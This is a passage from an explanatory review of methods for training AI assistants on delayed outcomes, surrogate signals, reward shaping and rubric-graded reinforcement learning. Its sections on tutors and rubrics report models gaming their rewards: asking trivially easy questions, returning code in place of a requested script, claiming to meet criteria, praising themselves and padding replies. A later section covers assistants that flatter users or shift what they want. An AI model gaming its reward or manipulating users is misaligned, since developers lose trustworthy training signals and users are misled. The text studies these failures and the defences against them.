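| Users helped | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Helped users who answer | 700 (10%) | 840 (12%) |
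| Other users who answer | 300 (10%) | 180 (6%) |
| Apparent success rate | 70% | 82% |

The false gap is about 0.27 standard deviations, more than five times the benefit the trial was meant to detect. Inviting more people would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Comparing overall response rates wouldn't expose the problem either, because they are almost the same, at 10% and 10.2%.

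It is usually better to invite fewer people and work harder to reach them, for example by paying them. The UK advice trial got about 95% of its participants back, and at that rate 6,400 answers would take only about 6,700 invitations. Sigerson and colleagues describe a related bias in short tests, which over-represent very active users and can miss people who don't use the product that week. Long tests have a different weakness, because companies often keep changing the product while the test runs, so the result reflects a series of versions rather than the one users started with.

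Waiting for later outcomes may not always be worth it. Across 200 tests at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months 95% of the time. The experts generally agreed that an early gain rarely turns into a later loss, but Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the exceptions. When Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality content, including clickbait, the affected users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattery may be more like clickbait than like the changes Netflix typically tests. The companies also compared early activity with later activity, so their results don't show whether early approval predicts later benefit.

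### One outcome for 300 replies

Suppose a user receives 300 replies in a month and then answers one question about how the month went. Working out which replies caused the result is called credit assignment.

If all 300 replies matter equally and together account for 1% of the variation in how people's months go, with health, work, family and luck accounting for the rest, each reply accounts for 1/30,000 of the variation. A developer could test one reply by giving a good version to half the users and a bad version to the other half. The difference in outcomes would be about 0.012 standard deviations, so the trial would need around 120,000 people per group to measure the value of just one reply in one situation.

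A training algorithm would have to give all 300 replies the same score. It would penalise a careful answer about a tax form because the user's relationship ended that week, or reward a flattering answer because the user got a promotion. Across millions of users these errors partly cancel out, since helpful kinds of reply should turn up slightly more often in good months. But the signal is so weak that even a small bias, such as the difference in who answers, could outweigh it. Anderson and colleagues warn that when the real outcome is this sparse and noisy, training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement.

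Developers already train coding agents on tasks with hundreds of steps and a single score at the end. An agent can attempt the same task 16 times from the same starting point, so the algorithm can compare the attempts. The same comparison isn't possible when an assistant advises a person, because the person can't live the same month again with different advice.

Delay also makes the data outdated. Cursor can train a new version of its coding agent about every five hours, so it could train about 144 newer versions while waiting 30 days for an outcome. Data about an old version's replies are still of some use, but they need correcting. The standard correction multiplies each result by the probability that the new version would give that reply, divided by the probability that the old version would. This becomes unstable for long replies. If the new version makes each word of a 300-word reply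 1% more probable, that reply counts about 20 times as much (1.01³⁰⁰ ≈ 20), so a few replies can dominate the result.

### Predicting the late outcome from early signs

Developers can avoid some of the wait by using surrogates, which are early signs that predict the delayed outcome. Medical researchers do this when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, before they know how long patients will live.

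In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early signs into one prediction of a late outcome. They use an older dataset that includes both to work out how the early signs predict the outcome. In a new trial, they measure only the early signs, predict each person's outcome, and compare the average predictions for the two groups.

For example, a company might want to know how a new AI tutor will affect students' marks in a June exam. Suppose that in past years each extra mark on a quiz after one week predicted 0.5 extra exam marks, and each extra piece of completed homework predicted 2. If the new tutor raises quiz scores by 4 marks and completed homework by half a piece, the predicted gain is 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 0.5, or 3 exam marks.

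Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Their estimate, based on employment in the first six quarters, was close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years. Its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was also 35% smaller. A trial would normally need about 2.4 times as many people to get the same reduction.

The method depends on three conditions. The new trial must assign people fairly, which randomisation takes care of. The early signs must predict the late outcome in the same way in the old data and the new trial, which is called comparability. The third condition, surrogacy, is the hardest to meet:

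P(late outcome | early signs, background, version) = P(late outcome | early signs, background)

Once the developer knows someone's early signs and background, knowing which version they used must not improve the prediction of the late outcome. This condition fails if the version affects the outcome in a way that the early signs miss. Athey and colleagues mention that smaller classes may raise pupils' later earnings through skills that test scores don't capture. It can also fail if something unmeasured, such as free time, affects both the early signs and the late outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change could then raise early engagement and lower later retention, a result known as the surrogate paradox.

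*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that surrogacy and comparability both require the relationship between early and late results to stay the same. Training on a surrogate tends to change that relationship. If quiz marks become the tutor's reward, the tutor can raise them by drilling students on the kind of question the quiz contains. A rise of 4 quiz marks would still predict 2 extra exam marks, but students might gain nothing in the June exam. One of Sigerson and colleagues' experts gave a similar example from online platforms. Suppose that people who are active on day 7 are usually active on day 60 too. A team could raise day 7 activity by sending everyone a notification that day, without making anyone more likely to stay.

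Surrogates are therefore safer for choosing between finished versions than for training, though still not completely safe. A company that always releases the version with the best surrogate score is also optimising for that score, only more slowly. Small standard errors don't protect against this, since they are calculated on the assumption that the conditions hold. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, several methods that relied on observational data misestimated the long-term effect, and sometimes got even its direction wrong. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments.

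### What Spotify learned about waiting

The best evidence that early signs can speed up learning about a late outcome comes from podcast recommendations. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) describe a bandit algorithm they developed for Spotify. This kind of algorithm learns which option is best by trying the options and recording the results. Here the options were podcasts, and the result was how many days a listener spent with a show in the 60 days after discovering it.

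Spotify can learn something before day 60 because the total becomes easier to predict each day. Someone who has listened on six of the first ten days will probably keep listening. The researchers used the history of 200 older shows to learn how listening on each day relates to listening on the others. For a new show, the algorithm starts with an estimate based on that history, then updates the estimate and its uncertainty daily.

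In simulations with real listening data, an algorithm that used only whether people returned the next day kept recommending weaker shows. One that waited for complete results did about as badly for the first 60 days. Impatient Bandits did only slightly worse than a hypothetical algorithm that had all 60 days of results immediately. Most of its advantage came from data on older shows, and without that data it did no better than the algorithm that waited.

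Spotify then ran a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users. The existing system was already optimized for 60-day listening, but it couldn't learn from shows listeners had discovered in the previous 60 days. Using the early data raised listening days per recommendation by over 50% for recently released shows, and by 7% across all shows in that part of the app. Listeners discovered slightly fewer shows per recommendation overall, so the change would have counted as a loss if discoveries were the only goal. Spotify later introduced the method for all users.

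This is strong evidence about podcasts, but the problem is harder for an assistant's developer. Thousands of people discover the same podcast, while an assistant may never give the same reply twice. Spotify largely avoids the credit-assignment problem because it counts only listening to the recommended show, and only if the user found it through the recommendation. The algorithm also chooses between existing shows, but training an assistant produces new replies, some of which may raise the early signs without improving the outcome. Listening days, like retention, also don't show that anyone benefited.

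### Using slow feedback for a few large choices

In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) use late outcomes for only a few decisions because such outcomes are scarce. They train a family of reasonable systems on plentiful fast feedback, such as clicks or ratings of single replies, then use the slow feedback to choose which system to use for each kind of user. In one calculation, a system has 50 settings, and fast feedback is enough to get 49 of them nearly right. Using slow feedback for only the last one cuts the slow data needed by about 98%, which could shorten collection from years to weeks.

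The test used conversations in which a language model played different users, such as a child or an expert. The fast feedback was the simulated user's rating of each reply, and the slow feedback was a judge model's judgment of whether the user was satisfied after five turns. The slow feedback set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for each kind of user. This gave better results over the whole conversation than using the same balance for everyone. Training on single turns alone produced replies that seemed acceptable individually but made the conversation worse.

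The feedback in all of their main experiments was simulated, and five turns is a short time compared with a decision to change careers. But the division of labour makes sense for an assistant. Follow-up surveys could show which of Anderson and colleagues' three roles (concierge, collaborator or coach) suits which kind of user, because that means comparing three options instead of millions of replies. However, slow feedback can only be used to choose among options that fast feedback has produced. If training on thumbs-up ratings had made all three roles flattering, the surveys would only identify the least harmful of them.

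### Three signals for training on conversations

Anderson and colleagues also propose ways to train on single turns and whole conversations. They suggest three signals, each more expensive than the last.

The easiest approach is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being. For the user who keeps seeking reassurance about a romance, a judge model could check whether the reply helps them live with not knowing, invites them to consider the other person's view, and offers sympathy without endorsing the user's interpretation. This works like a rubric and gives a score immediately. But the scores are an untested substitute for later outcomes until researchers check that such replies improve those outcomes.

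Developers can also train a value model to read an unfinished conversation and predict how things will eventually turn out, though this takes more work. They can then reward each reply according to how it changes the prediction. Training the value model requires many past conversations with known outcomes, so developers must run the follow-up surveys first.

The signal that takes the most work to collect is a comparison of whole trajectories, from the first message to the eventual outcome. Training would favour trajectories that ended in less regret or greater clarity. Nobody has to decide which reply mattered, but every trajectory needs a measured outcome. Fair comparisons would also be hard to find. Methods such as DPO compare two replies to the same prompt, while two users' trajectories begin with different problems, and the user who ends with less regret may have had an easier decision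 to make.

Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be biased and sparse. They reply that companies already optimise for unaudited proxies such as engagement and retention, which can also affect people's lives in the long run.

### What reward shaping guarantees

If developers use a value model, they have to be careful about how they turn its predictions into rewards. An assistant that earned a bonus whenever the prediction rose, with no penalty when it fell, could profit by repeatedly worrying the user and then reassuring them. Potential-based shaping, which Anderson and colleagues take from a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, prevents this. It adds the following amount to the reward for each turn:

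γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the turn and s′ the situation after it. The potential Φ is an estimate of how promising a situation is, and a value model can supply it. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now.

If γ is 1 and the estimated chance of a good outcome moves from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.4 and then 0.7, the bonuses are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.3. When the real outcome arrives, the developer adds it to the reward and sets the final potential to 0, which gives a last bonus of −0.7. The bonuses add up to −0.5 whatever the later estimates are, because each later estimate is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the starting estimate to subtract. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the total reward is 0.5 after a good outcome and −0.5 after a bad one.

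The assistant can't change the starting estimate, so the behaviour that is best with the bonuses is also best without them, even if the value model is inaccurate. If the model is accurate, the bonuses indicate early which turns helped, so the assistant can learn faster.

The guarantee doesn't mean that training will find the best behaviour, and a poor value model can slow the search. It also doesn't mean that the chosen outcome is the right one. If the outcome measure favours easy goals, shaping will help the assistant learn to suggest easy goals. As Anderson and colleagues write, shaping helps with credit assignment but not with specification.

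The guarantee also requires observing the real outcome. If the user in the example never answers the follow-up and the developer stops at the last prediction, the bonuses add up to 0.7 − 0.5, or 0.2, with no outcome to correct them. The assistant then gains by raising the value model's final prediction, another proxy it can learn to exploit. With a response rate of one in ten, this would apply to 90% of users.

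### Tutors trained to get correct answers

Tutoring avoids some of these problems, because a student's next answer arrives within minutes and is usually either right or wrong. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used this to train a mathematics tutor. They collected several possible replies for each point in a set of tutoring dialogues and scored each one:

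score = λ × (chance that the student's next answer is correct) + (1 − λ) × (teaching quality)

GPT-4o judged teaching quality with a rubric that included whether the reply found the student's mistake and avoided giving away the answer. The researchers set λ at 0.5, formed pairs of replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs with DPO.

The average predicted chance of a correct next answer was 0.65 with the trained tutor, 0.49 with GPT-4o and 0.45 with the human tutors in the dialogues. The trained tutor and GPT-4o had almost equal rubric scores. But no real students took part, which Scarlatos and colleagues call the most significant limitation of their work. Another language model predicted the chance of a correct answer, and GPT-3.5 had played the students in the original dialogues.

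The tutor improved its score mainly by asking easier questions. In one dialogue, a student had to work out the profit from buying strawberries at $50 a dozen and selling them at $30 for half a dozen. GPT-4o explained the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, which the student was predicted to get right with probability 0.59. The trained tutor asked for $50 divided by 2, which raised the probability to 0.84. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but a reward for the next correct answer doesn't distinguish useful steps from trivial ones. The rubric is meant to limit this problem. People also found it hard to judge which reply was most likely to produce a correct answer. When two university students ranked the replies this way, their agreement was 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

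*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor that chose between 20 teaching prompts and updated its choices daily using data from real Dutch high-school students. The researchers wanted to train it on exercise results, but only about a fifth of conversations led to an exercise on the same day. They instead used a proxy score from GPT-5-mini, which checked each conversation for 14 features such as curiosity and understanding. The score averaged 0.599 in conversations that led to an exercise and 0.560 in the rest, so it had some connection with behaviour.

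The simulation had wrongly led the system to choose prompts that had the student teach the AI, and data from real students corrected this by shifting it to supportive, step-by-step coaching. But the trial, with 656 conversations from 359 students, found no significant gain in learning. When the system used its top-rated prompt, 19.1% of conversations led to an exercise, compared with 19.6% for the company's usual prompt. When it sampled more varied prompts, 28.1% did, but that difference could still be due to chance. Confirming a difference that large would take about 400 conversations in each group, and the system sampled prompts this way only 20% of the time.

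Other trials have been more encouraging. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and conclude that AI tutors can improve learning, depending on how they teach, how engaged the students are and how researchers measure the result. There is much less evidence on whether students remember the material later or can apply it to new problems. Neither Scarlatos and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues trained a tutor on those outcomes. Students whose tutor always supplies the next easy step could give more correct answers during the lesson and still be unable to break down a problem by themselves.

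## Whether detailed judgments and criteria hold up under training, and what they cost

The mathematics tutor learned to ask easier questions because its reward depended partly on the student answering the next one correctly. More detailed feedback should reduce the reward for such shortcuts. For example, if a reply about quitting a job must show sympathy, raise the question of money and leave the decision to the user, flattery meets only one of these requirements, though it might earn a thumbs-up.

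The weakness in this argument is that one judge model usually marks every criterion, so a trick that fools the judge can work on the whole list and on thousands of other requests. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that models learn such tricks during training. None of these experiments trained an assistant on thumbs-up ratings for comparison, so they show that rubrics can be gamed, but not whether rubrics are harder to game than those ratings.

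### High marks for poor replies

A reply can meet the wording of a criterion but miss its purpose. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked for a sports broadcast script. The rubric required only that the output be a script, and the model in training returned Python code.

A reply can also mislead the judge by claiming to meet a criterion. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that learned to say their advice was the most relevant, and the judge often accepted the claim. *OPD Before RL* (2026) addresses this problem by requiring the judge to quote the passage that meets each criterion.

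Training can worsen any quality that the criteria don't mention. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. A reply that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same score as one that doesn't. *RubricArmor* (2026) warns that rubrics written by models sometimes leave out essential criteria, so a poor reply can get full marks.

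### When the judge's score and the quality part ways

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and in others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the replies but did not influence training.

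Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly accepted by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The medical model trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge improved on HealthBench from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained with the stronger judge finished at 31.6%. The scores GPT-4o mini gave during training kept rising almost to the end, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to stop early.

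The two judges scored 0.76 and 0.80 on macro-F1 against medical experts' marks, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted such a large difference. But training rewards answers that exploit a judge's mistakes, and GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as the stronger judge did.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge accepted a reply that met only part of a criterion, such as giving two examples when the criterion required three. In 35%, it gave credit for something the reply left unstated, such as the reason for a recommendation, and in 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

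Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o mini scored the model's replies for training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them independently as a check. On HealthBench-Hard, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then fell while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 points to 44. In science, Claude's score dropped from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600, and many of the late replies were little more than repeated headings and placeholder lists. Even if Claude is a stricter judge, that would not explain why its score fell while GPT-4o mini's rose.

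Both experiments rely on one model to find another's errors. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by introducing the error themselves. They gave Qwen3-4B a bonus for a habit unrelated to quality: praising its own answer, using certain words, adding a blessing or following a particular format. The model began exploiting the bonus in six of the eight settings, between steps 68 and 478.

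Training with the ordinary rubric raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a planted bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. The model also tended to find a bias sooner when the rewarded habit was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. In such cases, early gaming would look much like progress to anyone reading the replies.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

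Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three panel models compare replies from the untrained model and the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's reply on 78.4% without it. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
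|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on things a reply should contain and 8.6% on errors and other faults it should avoid. It is much easier to list facts that belong in an answer than to list every way it could be wrong or long-winded. Replies became almost three times as long and contained more false claims.

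No people rated these replies, and in the comparison without a rubric, the judges were instructed to mark conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors. The result therefore partly reflects differences between two written standards. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

Rezaei and colleagues' results also suggest that rubrics reward longer answers. Training on fixed rubrics written by people raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval from 30.0% to 46.4%, but its win rate after correcting for length barely changed, going from 28.2% to 28.0%.

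### Defences and their measured effects

A stronger judge helped most against judge errors, but it couldn't penalise faults that the rubric left out. Other defences change the rubric.

Li and colleagues revise the criteria during training. At each step, a judge model compares the highest-scoring reply with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the reply has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition. After the Python incident, it added a requirement that the script be a broadcast script, not a computer program. If the judge finds no exploit, it looks for a real difference in quality and uses it to write a sharper criterion.

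Any reply that breaks a prohibition scores zero. If the criteria were simply averaged, a reply that broke one prohibition but met the other four criteria would still score 0.8, so gaming could remain worthwhile. Removing the zero rule made results worse.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 300 steps. Gemini 3 Pro compared the model's replies with the GPT-4.1 references. With fixed rubrics, the win rate peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Two general criteria against known tricks delayed the decline until about step 220. With continuously revised rubrics, the win rate was still rising at the end of training, when it reached 47%. Scores on InfoBench were 81.2 with the fixed rubrics, 82.0 with the general criteria and 83.9 with the revised rubrics.

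Rezaei and colleagues add criteria by comparing the current model's replies with those of an earlier version. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. A fixed list of general criteria did about as well on the corrected measure, at 30.3%.

Developers can also refine rubrics before training starts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that developers should focus on telling very good replies apart. In the ideal case, training multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(score/β), where a smaller β means stronger training. If β is 0.1, the multiplier for a reply that scores 0.9 is about 55 times as large as for one that scores 0.5 (exp(4) ≈ 55). The trained model therefore writes mostly high-scoring replies, and scoring errors at the top of the scale do the most damage.

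Rubrics are weakest at telling strong replies apart. Zhang and colleagues' initial rubrics picked the better of two replies 66% of the time when a weaker model wrote the replies, but only 40% of the time when a stronger model did, with ties counted as mistakes. Refining the rubrics by comparing excellent replies raised accuracy on the stronger model's replies to as much as 49% and delayed overoptimisation. In health, the trained model's win rate against a stronger version of Qwen rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these head-to-head comparisons, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

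Yang and colleagues keep the rubric unchanged but ignore a random subset of its criteria at each training step, so that no single trick is rewarded every time. Dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The method requires nothing extra, but it only slowed the decline: the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. The researchers ran each setting only once.

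Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that averaging the scores of several judges did no better than using the best judge alone. Their method, which gives more weight to confident judges and ignores replies on which the judges strongly disagree, beat each individual judge on both HealthBench and GPQA Diamond.

Developers can also stop training before it starts making the model worse. Mahmoud and colleagues show the model the rubric, have it write replies, and then measure the probability it assigns to the same replies without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns to give such answers unprompted. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and measuring it requires no outside judge.

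### Can developers read and repair a bad rubric?

Supporters of rubrics can accept all of these failures and still point out that a rubric can be corrected, because anyone can read the words "a script" and see why the Python code passed.

The experiments support this reply when the developer has a good answer to compare with. In Li and colleagues' work, human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about gaming when it could see a reference answer, but with only 67.1% when it couldn't. Repairs made without a reference led to an InfoBench score of 77.4, compared with 81.2 for no repairs. GPT-4.1 can write a decent sports script, but a question about leaving a job may have several good answers that depend on facts the user hasn't mentioned.

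Rewording a rubric also does little if the problem is the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an attempt to make a judge of code quality match experts' ratings of 54 software projects. The judge's ratings matched the experts' exactly 46.3% of the time at first, and four rounds of rewording the rubric didn't improve this. The only gain came from changing the order in which the judge produced its answer.

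Reading a rubric is most useful for finding what is missing. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort almost 13,000 criteria and found that nearly all the weight went to criteria that reward adding content. They have not yet tested whether a better balance would fix the problem. On the current evidence, developers can probably find many flaws by reading their rubrics, but they should check each fix with a judge that was not used in training.

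### How far raters agree

Detailed labels also have to be reliable before training begins. In *TaP* (2025), people comparing 300 pairs of replies agreed with each other almost 80% of the time when they could choose either reply or a tie. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.47 for choices between two replies. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

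kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If raters chose each reply half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, so a kappa of 0.47 would mean they agreed about 74% of the time.

The same raters also marked passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, but their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible. This overstates their disagreement, because nobody had asked them to mark every good or bad passage. A rater might have missed a point that they would have accepted if shown it.

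More detailed questions can lower agreement in other ways. When researchers labelled users' messages for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, their agreement (kappa) was 0.74 with three categories but 0.60 with finer ones. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), which covers answers to clinical questions, detailed instructions brought a judge model's ratings closer to experts' on correctness when both used a three-point scale, but moved them further apart on relevance. Detail seems to help when raters can check the answer to a question, and to hurt when they have to make fine distinctions on matters of opinion.

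Raters sometimes disagree because one of them is wrong, and sometimes because their tastes differ. If two raters disagree about a drug dose and one changes their answer after seeing the guidelines, that rater had made a mistake. If one prefers a short answer and the other a long one, and neither has changed their mind a week later, they want different things. More raters and better instructions reduce error, but a majority vote on a matter of taste just overrules the minority, such as the WildChat users who wanted concise answers.

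High agreement between judge models can hide differences from human judgment, because judges that share the same taste would not correct each other. In *TaP*, models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which was more often than people agreed with each other. But in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), where replies were tailored to individual users, Llama 3.3 70B gave an average rating of 4.02 and people gave 3.18, with a correlation of only 0.38.

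### What each kind of label costs

A thumbs-up costs the developer almost nothing. The figures below for other labels come from different tasks and rates of pay, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The estimates for comparisons and critiques are based on assumed times and the $18 an hour that *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* reports as its raters' pay.

| Label | Time | Cost | Basis |
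|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | a second or two | unpaid | estimate |
| Pairwise comparison | 1–3 minutes | $0.30–0.90 | estimate |
| Rating on four questions | not stated | $0.50 | published |
| Written critique | about 10 minutes | $3 | estimate |
| Rubric by a clinician | 17.7 minutes | $29.50 | published |
| Rubric by a model | not stated | $0.02 | published |

The price for four questions comes from *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), a small study with student raters. Critiques can take much longer than 10 minutes. In *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), raters needed 30 to 40 minutes to find, grade and explain the contradictions in a pair of scientific peer reviews.

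Both rubric prices come from *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), which valued clinicians' time at $100 an hour. At those prices, rubrics for 20,000 medical questions, about as many as Gunjal and colleagues used, would cost $590,000 if clinicians wrote them and $400 if a model did.

It is unclear whether the clinicians are worth paying for. Rezaei and colleagues found that human-written rubrics gave better results than model-written ones on seven of nine measures, including an AlpacaEval win rate of 46.4% compared with 39.5%. Gunjal and colleagues found no such advantage when the model writing the rubrics had a reference answer to work from. Experts' time may therefore be better spent writing or checking reference answers, which Li and colleagues' repairs also depend on.

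Judging adds a running cost, because the judge has to mark every reply the assistant writes in training. With 16 replies to each of 20,000 questions, that is 320,000 replies for each pass through the data. If each judgment used 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 500 of output, one pass would cost about $190 with GPT-4o mini and $4,300 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at the prices Yang and colleagues list. Long replies cost more to judge. *DRBench Pro* (2026) recorded a cost of $0.27 per research report, which would come to about $86,000 for 320,000 reports.

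Yang and colleagues chose the cheap judge for training because the stronger one costs about 20 times as much. On these estimates, the stronger judge would still cost far less than rubrics written by clinicians, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that it would prevent most of the judge's errors. Revising the rubrics during training would add to the cost. *RubiCap* (2026) used a model to write rubrics for captions at about a cent per image, and says that rewriting them at every step would be far more expensive and would slow training.

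## Who decides what counts as a good outcome

A developer with a better judge model still has to decide what it should reward. Training on thumbs-up ratings leaves that decision largely to users at the moment they press the button. Follow-up ratings shift part of it to the same users weeks later, critiques shift part of it to recruited raters, and rubrics shift part of it to the experts or company staff who write the criteria.

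People can disagree about whether an outcome was good even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose an assistant helps someone leave a secure job to open a café. A year later they are poorer but proud of the café. A financial adviser might call this a bad outcome, while the owner calls it the best year of their life. A developer couldn't settle which verdict to train on by collecting more data on the owner's income.

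Anderson and colleagues add that training an assistant to satisfy each user ignores everyone else. For example, a partner whose savings paid for the café would not get to rate the advice. Anderson and colleagues want developers to limit harm to other people and to check whether an assistant flatters some groups of users while challenging others.

### Paternalism and the right to overrule

A company that trains an assistant for people's long-term good has to decide what that good is. Critics worry that this builds contested values into the product and that the assistant's pushback can become coercive. For example, an assistant trained to preserve relationships could keep suggesting counselling to someone with good reasons to leave. Heavy-handed guidance can also backfire because people tend to resist it.

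Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the well-being mode, get a brief reason for any pushback, and be able to overrule it. In the example, the assistant could mention once that the user had wanted to try counselling, then help them look for a flat. Knowing the reason lets the user correct the assistant, perhaps by explaining that they wanted counselling before they learned about an affair.

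The right to overrule has limits, though, because users can't object to something the assistant left out. Anderson and colleagues also concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want them audited. For example, a company could call the same mode "coach" for half its new users and "honest feedback" for the other half. If 20% chose it under the first name and 45% under the second, many of those choices would depend on the name.

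Companies chose to train ordinary assistants partly on quick approval and made them the default, so these assistants steer people too. A well-being mode therefore wouldn't introduce paternalism into a neutral product, though a company's idea of well-being could still be wrong.

### When the assistant changes the person judging it

One way to avoid imposing a company's values is to ask what users would approve of after thinking it over. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) apply this test to dependence in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its assistant to have. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it.

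This gives the user's considered judgment more authority than their first reaction. But the assistant may have changed the user by the time they reflect.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his old views. The original Bob rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, but the converted Bob rates it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three steps of conspiracy theories score as follows:

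| Whose judgment counts | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |

If the system learns from Bob's judgment at each step, converting him becomes the better strategy from the third step. If it learns from his final judgment, converting him is the better strategy immediately, because the objection he had before he was converted never counts. A follow-up rating resembles the second case. Carroll and colleagues put ordinary RLHF in the same category, since raters judge a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them. But a follow-up after a month gives the assistant much more time to change the user.

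Judging over a longer period can also reveal harm. Clickbait scores well if only the next click counts, but worse over a period long enough for users to stop trusting the recommendations. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods. Carroll and colleagues therefore find no length of time that reliably prevents bad influence.

Using Bob's initial judgment would protect him in this example. But if he had begun as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him one. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences could keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

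The numbers alone can't show whether a change is good. Suppose Bob hates running, and a coach gets him to keep trying it until he loves it. The scores could be the same, yet most people would welcome the result.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts. The most cautious allows only actions that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, no other action qualifies. They find that every rule either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are very simple, but they also make the problem easier than it would be in real life by assuming that the developer knows exactly what each version of the person wants.

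There is some evidence that assistants change what people want. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking AI made people more likely to want AI companionship. If those people later approved of their companion, it would be partly because they had used it.

Before people use an assistant, developers could ask them which changes they would welcome. Developers could later compare these people's views with those of similar people who hadn't used the assistant, to see whether it had changed their standards. The earlier answers would help developers judge whether a change was welcome, but people can also improve in ways they didn't expect to want.

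### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

In Carroll and colleagues' other main example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. One could argue that either instruction represents what Alice really wants.

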